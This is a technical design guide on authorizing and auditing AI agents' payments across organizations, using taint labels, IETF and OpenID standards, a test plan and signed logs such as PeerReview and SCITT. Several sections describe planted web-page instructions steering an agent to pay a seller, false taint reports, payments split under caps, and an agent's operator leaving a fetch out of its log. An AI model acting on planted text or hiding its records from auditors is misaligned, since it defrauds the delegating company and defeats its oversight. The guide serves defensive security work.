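C takes B's word that the task is tainted but not that it is clean, because a false report of taint makes B get an approval it didn't need, while a false report of a clean task lets A's money go out without the check A wanted, at no loss to B. Since a taint report restricts its sender, C can accept an unsigned one, even from a company it has never dealt with.

A claim that a task is clean needs a recent timestamp, a signer that C trusts, and a complete record of what the task has read. Few parties can supply both the trusted signature and the complete record. The operator of a gateway that carries all of the agent's traffic might, provided that B does not run the gateway. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks taint between agents, also makes taint harder to remove than to add. Labels accumulate until an explicit release rule allows an action, and a model's explanation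 cannot clear them. So C should ignore a message from B's agent explaining why the web page was harmless.

Whether a new kind of claim needs proof depends on whether believing a false one would permit an action or block one. Reports of approval and reports of taint both describe events, but a report of approval needs proof because it can permit an action that would otherwise be blocked.

The asymmetry no longer holds when a report restricts somebody other than its sender. A rival of Parts Direct could tell C that the task has read planted text, which would hold up Parts Direct's payment without harming the rival. C can guard against this by accepting reports only from companies that appear in the task's token or records. Khan and Syed limit the damage further by tying each report to one agent, one branch of the task, a time and a source, so a report about B's work on A's brake pads doesn't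 stop B's purchases for other customers. Deciding which operations are related to a report takes judgement, and Khan and Syed warn that a broad choice blocks legitimate work while a narrow one misses real dependencies.

An attacker can also cause true taint reports by getting B's agent to read an untrusted page. A report should therefore trigger a request for approval, not a flat refusal. The worst result is then extra work for reviewers, who grow less careful as requests pile up.

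B also has an incentive to leave the taint field out if C requires approval whenever B reports taint but pays at once when the field is missing. To remove that incentive, C has to treat a missing field at least as strictly as a report of taint.

### Four defaults for missing history

Khan and Syed give any required record that is absent, too old or unverifiable the state "unavailable", and never assume that it would have been normal. By default they deny the operation that needs the record, and they accept that this makes the service less available. C could also assume the worst, ask a person or allow small actions. To compare the costs, suppose that C receives 1,000 payment requests a day from agents and that 20 come with usable history. (Both figures are invented.)

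| Default | What happens to the other 980 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | all fail | nearly all of C's business with agents |
| Assume the worst | C treats the task as tainted and its budget as spent | only customers who can supply an approval and a current total can pay |
| Ask a person | somebody reviews each request | at two minutes each, about 33 hours of work a day |
| Allow small actions | payments below a threshold go through | losses up to the threshold, as often as an attacker can repeat them |

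When history is missing, assuming the worst is less strict than refusing under rule (1), because an approved payment still passes. Under rule (3), it has the same effect as refusing, because a C that doesn't know the total must assume the task has already spent its 500 euros and block every payment. C can avoid this only if A answers a live query or has given C its own allowance.

Asking a person works only if that person knows something about the task. C's staff cannot see what B's agent read. Somebody at A could judge the purchase, but without history C may not know that A exists. C therefore asks B, where software may answer instead of a person.

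Allowing small actions without history lets most ordinary requests proceed. One proposal Rampalli examines treats unfamiliar signers similarly. A signer whose key the receiver has not fixed in advance never gets full acceptance, and actions with serious consequences still require a fixed key. C could pay up to 50 euros without history, but an attacker could then split 500 euros into ten payments. C therefore also needs a daily cap for each customer, although an attacker could still obtain the combined total of the caps at C and D.

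A sensible default for a payment server like C is to allow small payments under a daily cap and assume the worst about missing history above it. Whatever the default, C should apply it only to the part of the decision that lacks evidence. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) describes a workflow where missing independent evidence leaves only the affected part uncertain. For example, if C cannot find out what B's agent read, it can still rely on A's signature on the order.

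C's log should also show why history was unusable. Rampalli lists five verdicts in order of precedence: unverifiable, conflicted, stale, missing evidence and admissible. B can fix a stale claim by sending a fresh one, but two records that contradict each other need investigation.

The drawbacks are much smaller if the task's owner chooses the default. Most of the 980 requests come from customers who have no rule about history, but A has one and can state it in the token it gives B. In Reece's draft, such a marking is carried inside the delegated authority, and later holders may tighten it but not remove it. A receiver that does not recognize the marking must treat the action as unauthorized. C can then be strict with A's tasks and treat its other customers as before.

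In the purchase, though, B is also a customer of C. If B logs in with its own account, C never receives A's token or the marking. Reece calls such a second route ambient authority, and the requirements assume it does not exist. A can keep its own money off this route by letting B spend it only through tokens that A issues and by not reimbursing B for payments from other accounts.

### Reece's ten requirements as a checklist

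Morgan Reece, of TowerGuardian Consulting, wrote the draft for the IETF's working group on the identity of programs that run across several systems. The draft lists requirements but does not propose a mechanism. It is an individual submission, last revised on 31 August 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it so far. According to a disclosure on the IETF site, Reece claims patent rights related to the requirements in the previous version, so a company should look into those claims before building on the requirements.

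| Requirement | Does it concern history? |
| --- | --- |
| R1: each handover can only narrow authority | no |
| R2: a company can verify authority from another without a special agreement | no, but checking signed records raises the same problem |
| R3: the receiver can decide without calling the first company | only as an obstacle, because it rules out a live query for the total |
| R4: the sender proves that it holds the right key | no |
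| R5: nobody on the way can change whom the agent acts for | only the identity of that party |
| R6: both the agent and the person behind it must be entitled to the action | no |
| R7: revocations are authentic, and the receiver knows how old its information may be | yes, for taint found late |
| R8: each party keeps records that resist tampering and fit together | yes, for a later audit |
| R9: the requirements work with existing formats | no |
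| R10: some actions need a person's approval, valid once and for that exact action | yes, for approvals |

R7, R8 and R10 concern history, but none of the ten requirements obliges C to learn what a task has read or spent. Reece places prompt injection out of scope. A system could therefore meet all ten and still let C make a payment because of a planted web page, unless A marks every payment as needing approval. In that case R10 enforces rule (1) without any record of taint.

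R3 is harder to reconcile with A's rules. Reece wants to avoid calls to the first company because they add delay, make the receiver depend on that company's service, and reveal to that company everywhere its agent acts. But if C is not allowed to ask A for the total, it can enforce rule (3) only by using an allowance set aside for it in advance.

Rampalli scored two proposals against R1 to R9. PEDIGREE, Rampalli's own, covers the chain of delegation, and the EMILIA Protocol covers the approval of a named person. Both rely on the underlying connection to prove that the sender holds the key (R4). Both meet R2 only conditionally, because on first contact C cannot be certain that a key belongs to the real company A.

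Reece includes reports on R10 from two teams that have built software. Both say they tie an approval to one exact action and accept it only once. Neither can yet carry the requirement for an approval inside the chain of delegated tokens. Until they can, C has to write that requirement into its own policy, because B could drop it before it reaches C.

### Taint found after the payment

Suppose C receives a clean claim from a gateway that A trusts, and pays at 10:03. At 10:20, the gateway's operator, G, finds that B's agent had read a saved copy of a web page at 10:00, which the gateway did not recognize as outside text. C's decision was correct on the evidence it had, but G now has to tell C that the evidence was wrong.

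The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for notices of this sort. One company sends signed events over a stream to others that have asked for news about a user, device or session. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains widely used login standards, approved the final version in September 2025. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the events for changes during a session. None is for taint, but three come close:

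- `session-revoked` ends a whole session, including any untainted work in it.
- `risk-level-change` reports a low, medium or high risk and can give a reason.
- `token-claims-change` gives the new value of a claim in a token that is already in use.

The `token-claims-change` event fits best, provided that the original token from G contained a claim about outside text. The notice could look like this (the values are invented, and the event's name is shortened):

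```json
{
  "iss": "gateway.company-g.example",
  "aud": "pay.company-c.example",
  "jti": "event-5521",
  "iat": 1791368400,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "jwt_id",
    "iss": "gateway.company-g.example",
    "jti": "token-7731-04"
  },
  "events": {
    "token-claims-change": {
      "event_timestamp": 1791367200,
      "claims": { "read_outside_text": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The notice was issued at 10:20 (`iat`) and the change happened at 10:00 (`event_timestamp`), so C can tell that its payment at 10:03 relied on a false claim. C can find that payment only if it stored the token's number with the payment.

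C cannot assume all is well because the stream is silent. The OpenID Foundation's framework lets a sender answer a request for news about a subject with "success" and then send nothing. If C hears nothing for a long time, it can request a verification event to test the stream, but the sender need not reply at once. C could stop accepting G's clean claims when the last successful test is more than a few minutes old. Because an attacker could remove a subject from a stream to hide misuse, the framework also lets the sender keep reporting on that subject for a while after its removal.

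C also has to check who sent each notice, or a stranger could send false taint reports through the stream. The OpenID Foundation's *New Shared Signals Drafts* lists a correction to an earlier draft, which did not require receivers to validate the issuer of an event.

Other work aims to stop all access. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, draft of July 2026) gives session revocation and credential change as examples of what companies would exchange. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request to revoke all of a user's tokens. Revoking them all suits a stolen account, but doing so for one tainted task would also stop everything else the user's agents are doing.

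A notice changes C's next decision, but Khan and Syed's model does not assume that C can reverse a completed action or interrupt one in progress. Kolhe dates the copying of customer data in the Drift theft to 8 to 17 August 2025, so it was over before Drift revoked its credentials. The later notice to Cloudflare was still useful because the company could replace the 104 API tokens the thieves had taken, though it could not undo the exposure of contact details.

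In the purchase, the remedy depends on how far things have gone:

- If C has not yet sent the money, it can cancel the payment.
- If the money has gone but the parts have not shipped, A can ask the seller for a refund, and the seller may refuse.
- If a seller has learned A's price ceiling, A can only change the ceiling or buy elsewhere.

C could hold payments to new payees for an hour. The notice at 10:20 would then arrive 43 minutes before the money left, but sales would be slower for every new seller.

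G should notify A and D as well as C. In Khan and Syed's model, a problem at a later agent marks the earlier agents' work on the same branch for review, but not their other tasks. A would therefore check the order that B returned and relabel any data it has stored from that order.

### A test plan

C can test its procedure with a test account for B and a payment server that moves no money. C should write down the correct result of each test before running it.

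| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strip the labels | removes the labels and history claim from a tainted request | C applies its default for missing history |
| Drop a record | omits the record of the web page and has B sign the rest again | C does not conclude that the task is clean |
| Replay a token | sends a used approval again, to the same machine, to a second one and after a restart | C pays once |
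| Present an older token | narrows a token, then pays with the original | C refuses if A's own conditions forbid the payment |
| Paraphrase tainted text | has B's agent restate a planted instruction for a second agent, which then pays | C asks for an approval |
| Near miss | asks for 301 euros, then for the approved 300 | C refuses, then pays |
| False report | reports taint from a company outside the task | C ignores the report |
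| Ordinary payment | sends a payment with valid history and approval | C pays |

The test plan includes an ordinary payment because a server that refuses every request would pass several of the other tests. In the test with the dropped record, C cannot detect that the record is missing, so the tester checks only what C concludes from a history that looks perfect. If the older token is accepted, A has to write the condition into the token itself.

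The paraphrase test needs two versions, one for explicit and one for implicit spread of taint. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls the spread explicit if parts of the data reappear in the result, possibly in altered form, and implicit if the data controls the agent's decision without appearing in the result. To test explicit spread, the page could include an instruction to pay Parts Direct, which B's agent then rewords. To test implicit spread, the page could include a claim that every other seller has run out of brake pads. The payment request would then contain nothing from the page, and a search for planted strings, as in MCPHunt, would find nothing.

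The tester should also send the paraphrase by two routes, one through B's monitoring software and one around it, because the guarantee in *Agentic AI Defense* covers only the monitored route. C has to ask B whether it knows of any unmonitored channels between its agents.

Suppose C runs 100 paraphrase tests and none fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent, so C can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. At a 3 percent failure rate, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, C would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

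This calculation does not apply to the replay test, because a signature check or a list of used numbers gives the same answer to the same input every time. As in Donno and colleagues' test, 100 repeats provide about as much evidence as one. C learns more by varying the input, for example by changing each field of the token in turn or sending two copies at the same moment.

Tests with a language model fall in between, because the model's output varies from run to run but the page does not. If runs on the same page tend to end the same way, ten runs on each of ten pages count for little more than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 26 percent, so C should record the number of different pages as well as the number of runs.

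## Auditing a task whose logs sit in several organizations

When company C checks a payment request, it relies on the history that B chose to send and doesn't see any records B left out. A federated audit reconstructs the task afterwards from the logs of separate organizations, so the auditor can also read what A, C, D and others recorded about the same events. This can uncover omissions because a message between two companies can leave a record at both ends, and hiding it then takes both companies.

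An audit starts after the sellers have been paid, so it cannot stop a payment, but it can establish which company broke a rule. Companies that expect an audit also have a reason to follow the rules.

### Pairing the records from both ends

The four companies have to prepare for the audit before the task begins:

1. A issues a task identifier, such as `company-a:7731`, and every company puts it in every record. Trace ids help to find entries, but anyone can make one up.
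2. The sender and the receiver of each message both sign a record of it that contains a hash of the content.
3. Each company regularly commits to its log by giving another party a signed hash of everything logged so far. If it later rewrites an entry, its own signature contradicts it.
4. When A asks for an audit, each company hands over its entries for the task.
5. The auditor pairs every "sent" record with the "received" record that has the same hash and lists the ones left over. Hashes work better than times here because the companies' clocks may disagree.
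6. When an entry names a company that the auditor has not yet asked, the auditor asks that company too.

The last step can miss an organization. A knows only B at the start, so if B's log has no record of C, the auditor has no reason to contact C. The receipts that Figuera proposes would help, because A could search the public log for the hash of the token it gave B and find every receipt issued by a service that accepted the token. Payments B makes from its own account would not appear, because they involve no token from A.

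### The web page that B left out

Suppose B's agent opened the page with part prices at 10:00 but B left the visit out of its log, then paid 300 euros through C and 300 through D without an approval. The auditor collects the logs and finds a matching record of receipt for every message sent. A sent the order to B, B sent payment requests to C and D, and B returned the finished order to A.

The audit immediately reveals the breach of rule (3), because C and D each signed for 300 euros and the limit was 500. The breach of rule (1) depends on the page, which does not appear in the logs of A, B, C or D, so whether the audit finds that breach depends on who else recorded the visit.

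| Who else recorded the visit | What the auditor finds |
| --- | --- |
| nobody | no sign of the page |
| a gateway that carries B's web traffic | a fetch at 10:00 that B's log lacks |
| the seller's web server | a visit from B's network, without a task identifier |
| a gateway whose operator helps B hide it | no sign of the page |
| nobody, because the agent read a copy saved the day before | no sign of the page in this task |

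In the last case no message left B's systems during the task, so no other company could have recorded the step. The same is true when B's agent looks something up in its own memory or passes something to another of B's agents.

Rule (2), which protects A's price ceiling, is also hard to audit. If B's agent told a seller the ceiling, B and the seller would each have a copy of the message, but the seller profits from the leak and has no reason to produce its copy. A might notice only that the winning offer was suspiciously close to the ceiling.

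A record in one log with no match in another shows that something is wrong, but not always who is at fault. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through invented cases of this kind. In one, an agent's log is signed and intact and lists three emails with attachments, while the email gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper calls the case undecidable. It reaches a firm verdict on another email, for which the agent, a server and the gateway each wrote a separate record. Those records agree on the recipient and the hash, and the server also recorded the user's approval. B's agent should therefore have a key that no person uses and sign its requests to the gateway with it. The gateway's operator could then prove that the fetch came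 from the agent.

### PeerReview's signed logs and witnesses

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) develops most of this procedure for networks whose computers belong to organizations that may not trust each other, and applies it to a file system, an email system and a system for distributing data to many receivers.

Each computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Entry number k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as "sent" or "received") and content cₖ. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining texts, its hash is:

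hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

A signature on sₖ and hₖ, which Haeberlen and colleagues call an authenticator, therefore commits the signer to the whole log up to that point. If B asked C for a payment under this scheme, the exchange would run as follows:

1. B adds a "sent" entry to its log. It sends C the request together with the previous hash, the entry's number and its signature.
2. C computes hₖ from what it received and discards the request if the signature does not match.
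3. C adds a "received" entry that includes B's signature, and returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log.

Afterwards each company holds the other's commitment. C cannot invent a request from B, because a "received" entry needs the sender's signature, and B cannot deny a request it sent. If C never acknowledges the request, B can take its copy to C's witnesses, other members of the network whose job is to check C.

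Witnesses can also detect a company that keeps two logs. In the paper's toy example, a server has 10 units of some resource and grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each grant looks correct to the client that receives it, and only the two clients together can see that the server promised 13. If the server shows each client a different log to hide this, the clients still forward its authenticators to its witnesses, who ask for all entries between the lowest and highest sequence numbers in them. A single chain cannot contain the hashes from both logs, so the server's own signatures prove that it cheated. Similarly, B could not show one log to C and another to D without being caught, provided that C and D both send B's authenticators to the same honest witness. A is the natural candidate, since its money is at stake.

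The guarantee holds only if every dishonest member has at least one honest witness. In a market of 1,000 companies where up to 10 percent cheat, each company needs 100 witnesses to be certain that one is honest. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, 6 are enough if the market accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that some company has only dishonest witnesses. Four companies that trade with each other need fewer, since each has only three possible witnesses in the group.

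In the last step, a witness replays the log by feeding the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the software and checking that the outputs match. This works only for deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, and a language model often doesn't. B could log the model's replies as inputs and let the auditor replay only the program that checks each action against the rules. The replay would then reveal a payment that the program allowed even though B's log shows the web page and the lack of an approval.

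*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes receipts that let an outside auditor recheck an agent's decisions. For every action, the agent and a governance service both sign a receipt that identifies the exact versions of the delegation, the owner's rules and the website's rules behind the decision. The auditor can fetch those versions and recompute the verdict. The design relies on the single governance service being trustworthy and on every receipt reaching an append-only log. It does not cover prompt injection.

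Replay cannot show that the recorded inputs were true or complete. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, which only a second station or a satellite image could reveal. They also show that a dishonest company can shield another by not reporting what it saw, as the gateway's operator does in the table above. A company that fails to answer may be hiding something or may have a broken server, so PeerReview marks it as "suspected" until it answers, and an honest member can always clear itself. PeerReview reserves "exposed" for members against whom there is proof.

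Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone is not enough where a fault does serious and irreversible harm, for example when a cash machine pays out money. The purchase is a similar case. They expect operators to configure their software more carefully if they risk exclusion or public embarrassment. That risk gives B a reason to install a proper check, but it does not deter the person who planted text on the web page, who signs nothing and has no contract with anyone. It also does not deter an operator that can come back under a new name, which is why PeerReview ties every key to a fixed identity.

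### Public logs and the SCITT architecture

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity, solves the omission problem for one kind of record. The authority that issues a certificate submits it to one or more logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Software that relies on the certificate checks the receipt, and auditors check that the log is consistent and only grows. An authority could still issue a false certificate for a bank's website and leave it out of the logs, but software that requires receipts would reject it.

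The method works because the issuer has to show somebody what it might want to hide. A also has to show its approvals, so C could refuse any approval that lacks a receipt from a log C trusts. But B never has to show anyone its record of the web page, so it can leave that record out of a public log without consequence.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) generalizes Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published the architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), as a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its published admission policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone can verify the receipt without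 contacting the service. Auditors can replay the whole log to check that the service followed its policy.

The document's examples all concern software, such as a statement that a component has passed a security scan, but the format also fits records of agents' actions. However, it guarantees less than the purchase requires. Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves only that the issuer made a statement, which may be false, and that an issuer can register some of its statements and withhold the rest. They advise against accepting a statement without a receipt from a trusted service.

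### Permits for single actions

*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) applies SCITT to agents. Before an agent's request goes out, the software that controls the agent signs a permit. The permit names the agent, the action, the policy and its version, and the decision (allow, deny or challenge), and it contains a hash of the exact request. After an allowed request, the software signs a closure record containing the outcome and hashes of the request it sent and the reply. A permit for an allowed request with no closure record points to an action whose result is unaccounted for, so an auditor should list it with the other unmatched records.

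Comparing the two hashes is supposed to reveal a request that changed between approval and dispatch. In the current software, the closure record copies its hash from the permit, so the two match regardless of what was sent. A separate check does compare the real request when it is sent, but it leaves no second signed record. If C also signed a hash of what it received, the auditor would have independent evidence. C would need to remove passwords, timestamps and trace ids before hashing, because the format leaves them out.

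A permit can have a parent. For example, A could issue a permit that lets B spend up to 500 euros, and B's software could issue a child permit for each payment. An auditor uses a published set of comparison rules to check that each child grants no more authority than its parent, and must not report success if any evidence is missing. The rules compare one child with its parent at a time, so both payments in the purchase would pass. To notice that they total 600 euros, the auditor has to find all the child permits and add up their amounts.

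Munoz says that a transparency log leaves the gap created by omissions "relocated, not closed", and that only a comparison with independent records can narrow it.

The draft is an individual submission with informational status. Munoz posted the first version in May 2026 and the second in July, and the draft expires on 19 January 2027. Munoz's company, Keel API, has published open-source software that issues permits and a separate program that verifies them. The software does not yet produce the signature format that SCITT requires, so its permits are not SCITT statements under the draft's definition. It writes closure records on a best-effort basis, and it leaves some permits without one and does not flag them. The published comparison rules cover only some of the limits the software enforces.

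A companion draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), connects permits to the identity systems that companies use for their programs. It starts from a separate IETF draft, on agent authentication, that lists what an audit record must contain. (WIMSE is the IETF working group that Reece's requirements address, and it has not adopted either draft.) Two items on that list matter most for the purchase.

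- The record must name the party on whose behalf the agent acts, when there is one. Munoz provides an optional field for this, but the software leaves it empty, so B's permits would not mention A.
- The record must include any risk state that influenced the decision. This is where a permit could note that the task had read outside text. The software stores the reason for a decision but computes no risk score.

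The draft also describes a claim that would let an access token point to its permit, so an auditor could trace a payment at C to the decision at B. The software does not issue that claim yet.

### What a shared log gives away

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel observed in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that administrators in different organizations may be business competitors and reluctant to share information. B's log would show A what B pays its suppliers, and C's log would show A how much business C does with A's rivals. Three arrangements reduce this exposure.

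| Arrangement | What the auditor can check | What still leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes only | pairs, order and later changes | the number and timing of messages, and any content that is easy to guess |
| Selected fields | rules that use only those fields | the disclosed fields, and the fact that others exist |
| Neutral auditor with full access | every rule the records cover | everything to the auditor, and the verdict to whoever receives it |

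As with A's price ceiling, a rival can guess a payment request from its hash unless the sender adds a random value before hashing. The sender then has to send that value with the message, or the hashes at the two ends won't match.

Even when hashes hide the contents of log entries, the entries can reveal patterns of activity. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares a log with related storage could work out the order in which a company built and signed its products. Figuera's protocol encrypts the contents of a receipt, but the header shows which service signed it and a hash of the agent's token. Anyone reading the public log could therefore count C's receipts and see which ones share a token.

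To disclose selected fields, B can hash each field of a record with a separate random value and sign the list of hashes. Later it reveals one field and its random value, and the auditor checks them against the list. The companies have to decide in advance which fields the rules need. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that each organization sign a log of the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. Others can check the log without seeing prompts. An auditor could use such a log to find a web fetch before a payment, but not to add up the payments, because the amounts are among the hashed arguments. The paper tested the design in a simulation.

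A neutral auditor avoids that difficulty but holds several companies' secrets in one place, where a thief or a careless employee could expose them all. Its verdict could also reveal one company's activity to another. If it told C that the task broke A's spending limit, C would know that another server had also paid. The auditor should report to each company only what that company needs.

### Who can run the audit and what the contract must settle

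A has the strongest interest in an audit and can run one itself if the others let it see their entries. B would be judging its own conduct if it ran the audit. The gateway operator is a poor choice because its records are part of the evidence. An accounting firm or the operator of a marketplace where all four companies trade could also do it.

The choice also depends on which organizations have agreements with each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems that one organization governs, systems where several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. The purchase falls between the last two. A has a contract with B, and B is a customer of C and D, but A has no agreement with either payment server and cannot demand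 their logs. A can require B to use only servers that have accepted the same audit terms, but this narrows B's choice.

Certificate Transparency shows that separate organizations can run a common log when the software that relies on the records checks for receipts. Products for agents are less advanced. According to Figuera, commercial products for monitoring agents collect records from the agent, its runtime or a proxy that its operator runs, so an auditor gets only B's side. Signet, a middleware project for MCP, comes closer to a two-sided record because the tool server signs its responses with its own key, but somebody still has to edit Signet's file of trusted keys by hand.

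The contracts have to settle several points before the first task:

- **Events.** Each company must know what to log. B's list should include web pages, files from earlier tasks and messages between its own agents, because no counterpart will record the last two.
- **Commitments.** The contract names the party that receives each company's signed hashes and how often. If B commits once a day, it has up to a day to rewrite its log, apart from entries that other companies already hold.
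- **Clocks and stolen keys.** A thief with C's key could sign a record with an earlier date. Figuera therefore uses the time at which the public log accepted a record to decide whether the key was still valid.
- **Retention.** Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months, because evidence may surface late. A proof of misconduct stays valid after the company deletes the log.
- **Silence and lost logs.** In one of the cases in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the server's log for the decisive hour had disappeared in a storage migration. The contract should set a deadline for handing over records and say who bears the loss if they are gone.
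- **Consequences.** A can hold back B's fee until the records match and make B liable for spending above the limit. In the purchase, B would owe A 100 euros for the overrun, and A would also need a term for payments made without approval, since the parts may be exactly what it ordered.
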